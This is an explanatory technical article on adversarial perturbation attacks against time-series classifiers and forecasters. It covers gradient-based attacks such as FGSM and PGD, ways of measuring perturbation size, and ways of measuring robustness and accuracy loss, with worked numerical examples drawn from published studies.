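# Perturbation magnitude and accuracy loss in adversarially attacked time-series models

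## What is an adversarial attack on a time-series model?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in a fixed order, such as hourly electricity use or the trace of a heartbeat. Machine-learning models turn such sequences into labels or forecasts. In an adversarial attack, someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, to make the output as wrong as possible or to produce a specific output. The attacker does this when the trained model is in use, without altering the model itself.

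Larger perturbations generally do more harm, but the amount of harm varies widely between models. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) tested two forecasting models with perturbations of the same maximum size. One model's error rose almost ninefold, while the other's rose by less than a fifth.

### Classification and forecasting

A time-series classifier takes in a whole series and returns one label. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an attack using spectrographs of coffee beans, which the classifier treats as series. The neural network correctly labels one sample as Robusta, but after a small perturbation it labels the same sample as Arabica, a more valuable bean. A dishonest seller could profit from this error. Accuracy,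 the usual measure of a classifier, is the share of test series it labels correctly.

A forecaster uses a series' recent values, called the lookback window, to predict its next values, called the horizon. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) trained a forecaster on a single customer's electricity use to predict the next 12 hours from the previous 84. On unperturbed data, its predictions differed from the true values by 6.53% on average.

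Since a forecast is rarely exactly right, its quality is a matter of distance. With ŷₕ for the predicted value at step h, yₕ for the true one and H for the number of steps in the horizon, the two standard measures are

MAE = (1/H) Σ |ŷₕ − yₕ|

MSE = (1/H) Σ (ŷₕ − yₕ)²

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a model's errors. Mean squared error (MSE) squares each error before averaging, so a few large errors can dominate it. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4, while errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give the same MAE but an MSE of 7. Some papers report the square root of the MSE (RMSE), which is in the same units as the data.

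### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a loss function small. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the clean input, δ the perturbation, f the model, y the correct output and L the loss. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes the L∞ norm, the largest change at any one time step, as the most common way to measure that size. For forecasters, the loss is usually the MSE or MAE. For classifiers, attackers use cross-entropy because it rises smoothly as the model's probability for the correct class falls, whereas accuracy doesn't change until the predicted label does.

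The attacker can instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) posed the problem this way for images. In either version, a deep network's loss has many separate peaks, and common attacks only approximate the true maximum.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: for each time step, how fast the loss changes as that value rises. Every value then moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

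δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Take a four-point series in standardised units (mean 0, standard deviation 1), a budget of 0.1 and some invented gradients:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −1.1 |
| Sign | + | − | + | − |
| Perturbation | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Perturbed value | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

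If the gradient stayed constant throughout the perturbation, the loss would rise by 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 1.1) = 0.195, which is an increase of about half if the clean loss were, for example, 0.40. The third point barely affects the loss, but FGSM moves it as far as the others because an L∞ budget limits each point's change separately, so moving one point doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

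In a real network the gradient does not stay constant. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore split the single step into many small ones of size α, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the total change back into the budget. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δₖ), y)), −ε, ε), starting from δ₀ = 0

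In the example, a first step with α = 0.04 gives a perturbation of (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, −0.04). Suppose the gradient at the third point then becomes slightly negative and the other signs stay the same. The second step gives (0.08, −0.08, 0, −0.08). The third would give (0.12, −0.12, −0.04, −0.12), which clipping reduces to (0.1, −0.1, −0.04, −0.1). The third point is now below its clean value, whereas FGSM put it above.

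*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes the same steps as BIM but usually starts at a random point inside the budget. After each step, the projection moves the perturbation to the nearest allowed one, which for an L∞ budget means clipping it. The random start matters because BIM can get stuck at a low local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. Researchers use the names loosely. Heinrich and colleagues, for example, ran PGD without a random start because it made no significant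 difference in their preliminary tests.

### Why random noise does less harm

Suppose that, instead of following the gradient, someone adds or subtracts 0.1 at random at each of the four points above. There are sixteen possible patterns of signs. One is the FGSM perturbation, which raises the loss by 0.195. The opposite pattern lowers the loss by the same amount, and the average change over all sixteen is zero. Random noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, at least while the perturbation is small enough for the gradient to approximate the change well.

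With four points, the gap between chosen and random perturbations is modest, since a typical random pattern shifts the loss by about 0.13 in either direction, but the gap widens as the input gets longer. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. A chosen perturbation that changes each input by ε shifts the output by εmn, because every change pushes the output in the same direction. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, and if the weights are equal in magnitude, the typical shift is εm√n. The chosen perturbation then shifts the output √n times as far, or about ten times as far for a 96-step lookback window.

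In early image experiments, Szegedy and colleagues reduced digit classifiers to 0% accuracy with adversarial perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% accuracy.

In the wind power experiment, the more vulnerable model was a convolutional network (CNN), which slides filters across its input. Its RMSE was 5.24% of installed capacity on clean data, 5.22% under the most damaging of 100 noise draws, and 46.18% under PGD. The other model was an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step. Its RMSE was 12.90% on clean data, 13.01% under noise and 15.30% under PGD. The attacker could alter tens of thousands of wind speeds on the CNN's weather maps but only a short hourly series for the LSTM. The results fit the argument about input length, but the comparison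 can't isolate the effect of length because the models also differed in architecture and data.

Noise can increase a model's error as much as an adversarial attack does. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, compared noise with an attack at 2% of each dataset's mean value. On Istanbul traffic data, a forecaster built on GPT-4 had an MAE of 0.779 on clean inputs, 0.864 under noise and 1.214 under attack. But on exchange-rate data, TimesNet, a conventional forecasting network, had an MAE of 0.184 on clean inputs, 0.195 under noise and 0.194 under attack. Their attack is weaker than PGD with full access to the model, because it had to estimate gradients from the model's outputs and it steered the forecast towards a noise-like target instead of maximising the error directly.

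Researchers disagree about how far linearity explains these effects. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that clean inputs and their FGSM counterparts lie in different linear regions of the networks tested, and that these networks are significantly more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions. This is a serious objection to the claim that networks fail because they are too linear. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with noise, which requires only that the gradient point in a harmful direction. It is also a good reason to recompute the gradient at each step, as BIM and PGD do.

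### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, so they can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, at most. A transfer attack doesn't require querying the model to create the perturbations. The attacker builds a substitute model, attacks it, and tries the resulting perturbations on the real one. The success of transfer varies. When Szegedy and colleagues applied perturbations that always fooled one digit classifier to other digit classifiers, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%.

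Most studies assume a white-box attacker, though few real attackers would have that much access. Anand and Pappas give their attacker access to the forecaster, the historical data and even the alarm threshold of the system meant to detect the attack, arguing that a defence should hold in the worst case. This assumption makes a considerable difference to measured accuracy. An image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

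Full knowledge of the model does not guarantee a strong attack, however. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested forecasters pretrained on many kinds of series in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* On all eight datasets, a query-only attack increased the error of one forecaster, TimeMoE, more than PGD did, perhaps because the model's internal routing disrupts the gradients PGD uses. Low error under PGD can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack failed.

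Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack maximises the error without aiming for a particular result. A targeted attack pushes the output towards a chosen result by minimising the loss with respect to that result, instead of maximising it with respect to the truth. With two classes, as with the coffee beans, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong answer. It matters more in forecasting, where the target might be a reversed trend or a slow upward drift. Heinrich and colleagues add a semi-targeted attack, which makes the forecast as wrong as possible while keeping it within set bounds. Without such bounds, an untargeted attack on a wind farm's forecast might produce an output so implausible that the operator notices.

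### The missing future

To solve the optimisation problem above, the attacker needs y, the correct output. This is a small difficulty when attacking a classifier, because the attacker can usually see what the series represents or use the model's own label instead. In forecasting, y consists of future values that are not yet available at the time of the attack.

The attacker usually uses the model's own clean forecast as the reference instead, and pushes the output as far from it as possible. With squared error, the loss and its gradient are both zero before any perturbation, because the output equals the reference, so an FGSM step leaves the input unchanged. Starting from a random point, as PGD usually does, avoids this problem. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) adds small random values to the forecast, up to a tenth of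 the perturbation budget. The stated purpose is to vary the direction of attack, but the random values also make the initial gradient nonzero.

Moving a prediction away from the clean forecast does not always increase its error. If a model predicts 10 and the true value turns out to be 12, an attack that shifts the prediction to 9 raises the error from 2 to 3, but an equal shift to 11 lowers it to 1. This matters less when the clean forecast is more accurate. In the traffic experiments, lacking the true future seems to have weakened the attack only slightly. The headline degradation was 67.8% with the clean forecast as a substitute reference and 68.65% with the true future. Working through a substitute model weakened the attack more, reducing the degradation to 56.67%.

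Not every study withholds the true future values from the attacker. The untargeted attacks on wind power forecasts used the true output as their reference, so the resulting errors are best taken as a stress test. Targeted attacks don't need the true output, because the attacker chooses the reference.

### From images to forecasts

The field began with images, in work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and the introduction of FGSM a year later. Time series followed when *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (Chen, Tan and Deka, 2018) reported attacks on a classifier of power-quality disturbances and a forecaster of building loads. The following year, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested deep classifiers on 85 datasets. They knew of only one earlier attack on time-series classification, against a nearest-neighbour method on one simulated dataset. Work on forecasting grew more slowly.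 According to Su and colleagues, researchers first applied the image attacks almost unchanged, replacing the classification loss with squared error, and only later designed attacks around the structure of a series, for instance by choosing which time steps to perturb. *INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) applies that idea to live data, where the attacker can store only a short stretch of the past. Its attack raised the prediction error by a factor of up to 2.42 while perturbing fewer than 10% of time steps.

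## How is the size of a perturbation measured?

The size of a perturbation depends on both how many time steps it changes (fewer than 10% in *INTARG*) and how much it changes each one. Researchers combine these two measures in different ways.

### The L∞, L2 and L0 norms

For a perturbation δ = (δ₁, …, δ_T) over T time steps, the usual measures are

‖δ‖∞ = max |δₜ|, the largest change at any step

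‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δₜ²), the Euclidean length of all the changes together

‖δ‖₀ = the number of steps where δₜ is not zero

The perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) has an L∞ norm of 0.4, an L2 norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and an L0 norm of 2. Doubling both nonzero entries would double the L∞ and L2 norms but leave the L0 norm at 2, so an L0 budget alone does not limit how far a value can move.

The choice of norm also changes the shape of the attack. In the four-point FGSM example above, every value moved by 0.1, which gives an L2 length of 0.2 and an estimated rise in the loss of 0.195. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can increase the estimated rise to 0.254 by moving each value in proportion to its gradient. The perturbation is then roughly (0.09, −0.03, 0.01, −0.17). The fourth value moves much further than an L∞ budget of 0.1 would allow, while the third hardly moves. Gu, Zhong and colleagues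 (2025) give a theorem to the same effect in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* and choose an L2 budget partly for that reason.

### How series length affects the numbers

If every value in a series of T steps changes by 0.1, the L∞ norm of the perturbation is 0.1 however long the series is. The L2 norm is 0.1 × √T, which is 0.49 over 24 steps and 2.24 over 500. An L2 budget of 0.49 is therefore much tighter on the longer series, where it allows a uniform change of only 0.022 per step.

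A standardised series of T steps has an L2 length of √T, because its squared values average 1 and so sum to T. This L2 length is 4.90 for 24 steps and 22.36 for 500, and a change of 0.1 at every step has an L2 length 10% as large in both cases. Dividing a perturbation's L2 length by √T therefore gives a relative size that can be compared between short and long series. This relative size is also the root-mean-square change per step, in standard deviations. For a series with several channels, T is the total number of values, so 200 readings from a three-axis accelerometer count as 600.

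Converting a budget is less exact than converting a known perturbation. If at most k steps change, then

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √k · ‖δ‖∞

Over 96 steps, a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 0.1 can have an L2 length of up to 0.98. An L2 budget of 0.98 would also let the attacker put the entire change into one step, creating a spike of almost a full standard deviation.

### What ε is a multiple of

The size of a perturbation budget of 0.1 depends on its units. In standardised units, it allows a change of up to a tenth of a standard deviation at every step, including steps where the value is zero, because zero is the mean. Series with different spreads get the same budget relative to their spread. The size also depends on which standard deviation the researchers used. If they calculated it over the whole training set, and one window's standard deviation is only a fifth as large, then ε = 0.1 is half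 of that window's standard deviation.

Su and colleagues instead limit the change in each value to 10% of that value, so a value of zero can't change at all. This is sensible for solar output, where a positive reading at midnight would reveal the attack, but the allowed change then depends on where the scale puts its zero. Ten percent of 20 °C is 2 degrees, while 10% of the same temperature in kelvin (293 K) is 29 degrees.

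Standardising the data also shifts the zero point, which changes how far a percentage budget lets each value move. Suppose an electricity load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. On the raw values, a 10% budget lets a load of 100 move by 10, or half a standard deviation. After standardisation, the same load has a value of zero and cannot move at all, while a load of 140 can move by 4 instead of 14. Su and colleagues appear to have used standardised values, since their clean MSEs are all below 0.7 on electricity, transformer and traffic data. If so, the largest perturbation they allow has a relative size of 0.1, the same as a uniform change of a tenth of a standard deviation, but most of it falls on the peaks and troughs.

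The attack on the GPT-4 forecaster described earlier limited the perturbation at every time step to 2% of the dataset's mean. Individual values of zero can therefore still be changed, but a series that averages zero could not be perturbed.

Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input window to make budgets consistent across series of different scales. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, however, so the budget measured in standard deviations is ε times the standard deviation. It therefore still depends on the scale of the series, and even on its units. With ε = 0.5, each value of a load with a standard deviation of 0.5 megawatts can move by a quarter of a standard deviation, but if the same load is recorded in kilowatts, each value can move by 250 standard deviations. Multiplying ε by the standard deviation would have avoided this. The paper's pseudocode leaves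 out the variance and applies ε directly, which gives the same budget only for windows with a variance of 1. It is uncertain which version produced the results.

Perturbation budgets in physical units, such as degrees or metres per second, are the easiest to judge for plausibility because an engineer can compare them with a sensor's accuracy. Such a budget allows the same change at every value, including values near zero, but that change is larger relative to the normal variation of a series that varies little. The table shows how far one value could move under each convention, in standard deviations, for a series with a mean of 10.

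| Budget | At a value of 0 | At a value of 10, standard deviation 2 | At a value of 10, standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standardised units | Same as at any other value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% of each raw value | No change allowed | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 × variance | Same as at any other value | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 physical units | Same as at any other value | 0.25 | 1 |

The variance rule and the physical budget rank the two series in opposite orders. Which series appears more fragile could therefore depend on the rule a study uses, even if the model is equally sensitive to both series.

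### Limiting both the number and the size of changes

Zhang and colleagues argue that a single norm is too coarse for time series, because an attacker who rewrites a few readings heavily poses a different problem from one who nudges them all. Their budget combines two limits:

‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the length of the lookback window and r is the share of its steps that the attacker may change. With L = 128 and r = 0.25, the attacker can change 32 steps, each by up to ε. If the window has a variance of 1 and ε is in standardised units, the largest relative size of the perturbation is ε√r. Changing 32 steps by up to 0.5 each therefore gives the same maximum relative size, 0.25, as changing all 128 steps by up to 0.25 each.

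There are about 10³⁰ ways to choose 32 steps out of 128, far too many to try. By default, Zhang and colleagues perturb the last steps before the forecast begins, because they found that gradients tend to be largest there. A different set of 32 might do more damage, so the errors they report for r below 1 may understate what is possible within the budget. Under this default, a smaller r also means that the attacker can alter only the newest data.

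No combination of norms covers every practical limit on an attacker. For example, an attacker who changes a reading must change it in the same way in every window that contains it.

### When pointwise distance misleads

All three norms compare each value with the original value at the same time step. If a pattern arrives slightly late, the norms are large even though its shape is intact. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small shift in time raises the norm distance between two series from 0.2 to 1.4.

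Two series can be close under a norm and still belong to different classes. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, looked for such pairs in several datasets. In Chlorine Concentration, whose series have 166 steps, they found series from different classes within an L2 distance of 0.3. That distance, a root-mean-square difference of only 0.023 per step, is about the size of the average FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.3. In a dataset of human activities and postures, many series from different classes were less than 1.5 apart in L∞ distance, while Carlini–Wagner, a standard attack, produced several perturbations of 1.5 or more.

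*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) reports a similar overlap in WISDM, a dataset of accelerometer readings. Some series from different classes lie within an L2 distance of 2, but PGD and FGSM needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series.

If a perturbation really turns one activity into another, the classifier should change its prediction, and counting that change as an error overstates the model's weakness. These close pairs show that this can happen, but not how often, because they are the nearest neighbours across a class boundary, and a perturbation of the same length in another direction may not change the true class. Some pairs may also be close because of a labelling mistake.

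### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series after stretching or compressing them in time to line up their shapes. One value can match several neighbouring values in the other series, but every value must be matched and the matches must stay in time order. The DTW distance is the smallest total difference between matched values that any such matching gives.

Let x = (0, 0, 5, 0) and z = (0, 3, 0, 0). Both contain one peak, but the peak in z is lower and comes a step earlier. The algorithm fills in a table of cumulative costs, starting from the top left:

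C(i, j) = (xᵢ − zⱼ)² + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

Each cell contains the distance between xᵢ and zⱼ plus the smallest total among its predecessor cells. The top-left cell has no predecessor, so it contains only its own distance.

| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 3 | z₃ = 0 | z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| x₃ = 5 | 25 | 4 | 29 | 34 |
| x₄ = 0 | 25 | 13 | 4 | 4 |

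The bottom-right cell gives the distance, 4. The path back from that cell with the smallest total matches x₁ and x₂ to z₁, the two peaks to each other, and x₄ to both z₃ and z₄. Only the difference between the peaks' heights adds to the distance. Without warping, the squared differences add up to 9 + 25 = 34.

Belkhouja and colleagues add up the costs along the alignment path, as in this example. Liu and colleagues then take a root of the total, which would make the distance here 2. A DTW budget of 1.0 in one paper is therefore not comparable with the same number in the other.

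A DTW budget also admits more series than a squared Euclidean budget of the same size. DTW can always match each step with its own counterpart, along the table's diagonal, which gives a total equal to the squared Euclidean distance. Because DTW uses the matching with the smallest total, the DTW distance is never larger than that. Every series within a squared Euclidean budget is therefore within the same DTW budget, but the reverse is false. For example, a budget of 10 admits z under DTW but not under the Euclidean measure. Belkhouja and colleagues prove the general result and present the larger set as an advantage for finding weaknesses that Euclidean attacks miss. But an attack can also do more damage at the same numerical budget simply because the DTW budget is looser.

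Unlimited warping can match series that look nothing alike, for instance by pairing one value with most of the other series. For this reason, Belkhouja and colleagues exclude the most extreme alignments. Liu and colleagues match values only if they are at most four steps apart, in windows of 50.

Whether a shift in time should count as a small perturbation depends on the task. Belkhouja and colleagues point out that the concept a model is learning determines which changes should not affect its output. Someone walking is still walking if the recording starts half a second later, so DTW suits activity recognition. But it matters a great deal to a grid operator if the evening peak in demand appears to come two hours early, even though the DTW distance could be close to zero.

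### Statistical features and frequencies

Belkhouja and Doppa measure size by what happens to a series' summary statistics. An attack is within budget if

|Sᵢ(x + δ) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for every chosen feature Sᵢ

with a separate limit εᵢ for each feature. With several channels, the limit applies to the channel where the feature changes most. They began with nine candidate features and kept those that their optimisation could hold close to the original values. The final sets contain the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness or kurtosis, which describe the asymmetry of the values and the weight of their extremes.

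None of these features depends on the order of the values. They would all stay the same if the peak in (0, 0, 5, 0) moved one step earlier, or if the night and day values in a record of electricity demand were swapped. The budget therefore keeps the distribution of the values similar, but it can't guarantee that the series keeps its meaning. Autocorrelation, which compares a series with a delayed copy of itself, was the only one of the nine candidates sensitive to order, and it is not in the final sets. The root mean square adds little, because the mean and standard deviation already determine it.

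Gu and colleagues limit the frequencies in a perturbation as well as its L2 norm. They use a discrete cosine transform to split the perturbation into slow and fast waves. They then remove the slow waves, which are visible as shifts in level, and scale up the remainder to restore the original L2 norm. If the slow waves account for 36% of the squared norm, the remainder has 80% of the original norm and must be scaled up by a factor of 1.25. Two perturbations with the same L2 norm can therefore look different, one like a step and the other like jitter.

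Zhang and colleagues do the opposite in one of their query-only attacks, keeping only low frequencies so that the perturbation is smooth. Each kind of perturbation is noticeable on some series. Jitter is hard to see in a noisy heartbeat trace but stands out on a smooth temperature curve, where a slow drift would be harder to spot. Jitter is also easier than drift to remove by smoothing the input.

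### Published budgets on a common scale

Where possible, the table expresses each budget as a relative size, which is the largest permitted L2 length divided by the length of a standardised series. A value of 0.1 corresponds to a change of a tenth of a standard deviation at every step. Zhang and colleagues average their main results over a range of budgets, with ε and r each taking the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and their two rows show the ends of that range. The largest perturbations in that average can be eight times as long as the smallest.

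| Source | Stated budget | Values per series | Relative size | What the conversion assumes, or why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 10% of each value | 96 | 0.10 | Standardised inputs; for raw values it depends on the mean and spread |
| Zhang and colleagues, smallest | ε = 0.25, r = 0.25 | 128 | 0.125 | Windows with a variance of 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, largest | ε = 1, r = 1 | 128 | 1.0 | Windows with a variance of 1 |
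| Belkhouja and Doppa, Chlorine Concentration | FGSM with ε = 0.3 | 166 | 0.023 | Standardised series and ε as an L2 length |
| Belkhouja and colleagues, WISDM | ε = 2 | 600 | 0.08 | Standardised series and ε as an L2 length |
| Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 forecaster | 2% of the dataset's mean | Varies | Not convertible | Needs the ratio of mean to standard deviation |
| Liu and colleagues, anomaly detection | DTW distance of 1.0 | 50 per channel | At least 0.14 for one standardised channel | The upper limit depends on the shape of the series |
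| Belkhouja and Doppa, feature budget | A limit on each statistic | Varies | Not convertible | Reordering the values can change the series greatly at no cost |

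## How is the loss of accuracy measured?

For classifiers, researchers can count the series that a model still labels correctly under attack at a given perturbation budget. A forecast isn't simply right or wrong, so for forecasting models they compare the error with and without the attack. How they make this comparison can affect which model looks more robust.

### Robust accuracy and the minimum perturbation

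Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test series that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within that budget. The minimum perturbation of a series is the size of the smallest change that makes its label wrong, or zero if the label is wrong already. With dᵢ for the minimum perturbation of series i and N for the number of series,

robust accuracy at ε = (number of series with dᵢ > ε) / N

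Suppose a classifier mislabels one of ten test series without any attack, and the other nine have minimum perturbations of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50.

| Budget ε | Series still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

A robustness–perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against ε. In this example, the curve starts at the clean accuracy of 90% and drops by ten points at each minimum perturbation. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing single numbers with such curves, though they plotted the share of errors instead of correct answers.

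The formula for attack success rate in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) counts every series with a wrong label after the attack, which gives four out of ten, or 40%, at ε = 0.05. Leaving out the one series misclassified before the attack gives three out of nine, or 33%. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts every series whose label changes, whether or not the original label was right. A classifier that gives every series the same label would therefore have a perfect margin curve, however inaccurate it was.

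Some studies reduce the curve to one number, such as the median minimum perturbation (0.07 in the example) or the area under the curve. The area equals the average minimum perturbation, which is 0.129 in the example, but the two most robust series account for 62% of it. Cinà and colleagues add that the area depends on clean accuracy, so it doesn't fairly compare models whose clean accuracy differs.

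In practice, nobody knows the minimum perturbations of a deep network. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of 0.07 shows only that the minimum is at most 0.07. If a weak attack needed 0.07 for the series whose true minimum is 0.05, the measured accuracy at ε = 0.05 would be 70% instead of 60%. Measured curves therefore lie on or above the true curve, as long as every perturbation counted as a success was allowed.

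That condition can fail when software prepares the data before classification. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), a study of a classifier at a particle collider, therefore reports two figures. The first is the robust accuracy that the attack software returns. For the second, the researchers convert each perturbed input back into a sensor signal and count the attack only if that signal is within the budget and still changes the label.

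Researchers can compute a curve of accuracy against ε by running a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at each ε, or by searching once for the smallest successful perturbation of each series and calculating the accuracy at every budget from those perturbations. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with a group of attacks, keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each input. Adding attacks or computing time can then lower the measured curve towards the true one but cannot raise it.

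### Why a single budget can mislead

Which of two classifiers looks more robust can depend on the perturbation budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) illustrates this with one classifier that has no errors at a budget of ε but gets everything wrong at 2ε, and another that gets half of its inputs wrong at both. The example introduces a comparison of real image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The table converts their error rates to robust accuracy, with budgets given as L∞ limits on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

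| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (on perturbed images) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss function | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins and adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at the smallest budget and last among the four robust methods at the largest, where it trails the next method by only one point. It would look best in a paper that reported only ε = 1/255, while the robust loss function would look best in one that reported only ε = 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two separate finite lists of budgets, they construct data and two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the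 second. They found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

Scionis and colleagues found the same instability in newer models. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under L∞, however, they saw only one pair of models change order beyond the standard budget. Testing at a single budget is therefore riskier in some settings than in others, and identifying those settings requires the full curves. Ranks also do not measure the size of the gaps between models, so a move of five places can reflect a difference of a few points.

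Training a model for one budget can change the slope of the curve near that budget, as Risse and colleagues found on two of the image datasets they tested. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond that distance, which gives good results at the budget researchers report without making the model more generally robust.

The choice of norm can also change the shape of the accuracy curve. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. For a curved decision boundary, they construct data in which all points are the same L2 distance from the boundary but their L∞ distances differ. The L2 curve therefore falls all at once, while the L∞ curve falls in steps.

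Part of the fall in accuracy is unavoidable. In a set of human activity recordings that Risse and colleagues examined, with features scaled from 0 to 1, the two closest recordings from different classes are 0.26 apart in L∞ distance. The point halfway between them is 0.13 from each, and a classifier can give it only one label. A budget of 0.13 is therefore enough to make any classifier wrong on at least one of the two, although Risse and colleagues put the start of this trade-off at the full 0.26.

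### Measuring the damage to a forecast

For a forecasting model, the curve plots the error under attack against the perturbation budget. It starts at the error on unperturbed data and normally rises, with no fixed upper limit. Researchers often convert the error to a ratio or a score to compare models or datasets.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Error against the true values | Distance from the attacker's target |
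|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 20 | | |
| Clean forecast | 12 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Forecast under attack | 13 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Attacker's target | 16 | 14 | | |

Both hours have the same error in each comparison, so MAE and RMSE agree. The relative degradation is the increase in error divided by the clean error:

(3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5, or 50%

Zhang and colleagues extend this ratio to targeted attacks and call it Relative Error Deviation (RED). For an untargeted attack, RED is the relative degradation with a small constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. For a targeted attack, it is the share of the distance to the target that the attack has closed, which is (4 − 3) / 4 = 0.25 here. A higher RED means a more successful attack in both cases, but a targeted RED can't exceed 1, because an attack can't close more than the whole distance, while an untargeted RED has no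 upper limit.

It is unclear what Zhang and colleagues measure untargeted errors against. In their algorithm, the reference is the clean forecast, but then the clean error would be zero and RED could never be negative. One published value is −0.01, so they presumably used the true future values for the reported errors.

Heinrich and colleagues use scores from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). The performance robustness score (PRS) depends on how much the error has grown:

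PRS = min{1, exp(1 − error under attack / clean error)} = exp(1 − 3/2) = 0.61

The deformation robustness score (DRS) depends on how much closer the forecast has come to the attacker's target:

DRS = min{1, exp(1 − clean distance / distance under attack)} = exp(1 − 4/3) = 0.72

The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) is their harmonic mean, though users can give one of them more weight:

TARS = 2 × PRS × DRS / (PRS + DRS) = 0.66

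The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low, which is useful because an attack can miss its target and still ruin the forecast. For semi-targeted attacks, the DRS uses the distance by which the forecast lies outside the attacker's bounds. If the clean forecast was outside these bounds and the attack moves every value inside, the DRS is practically zero, even if the forecast had to move only slightly.

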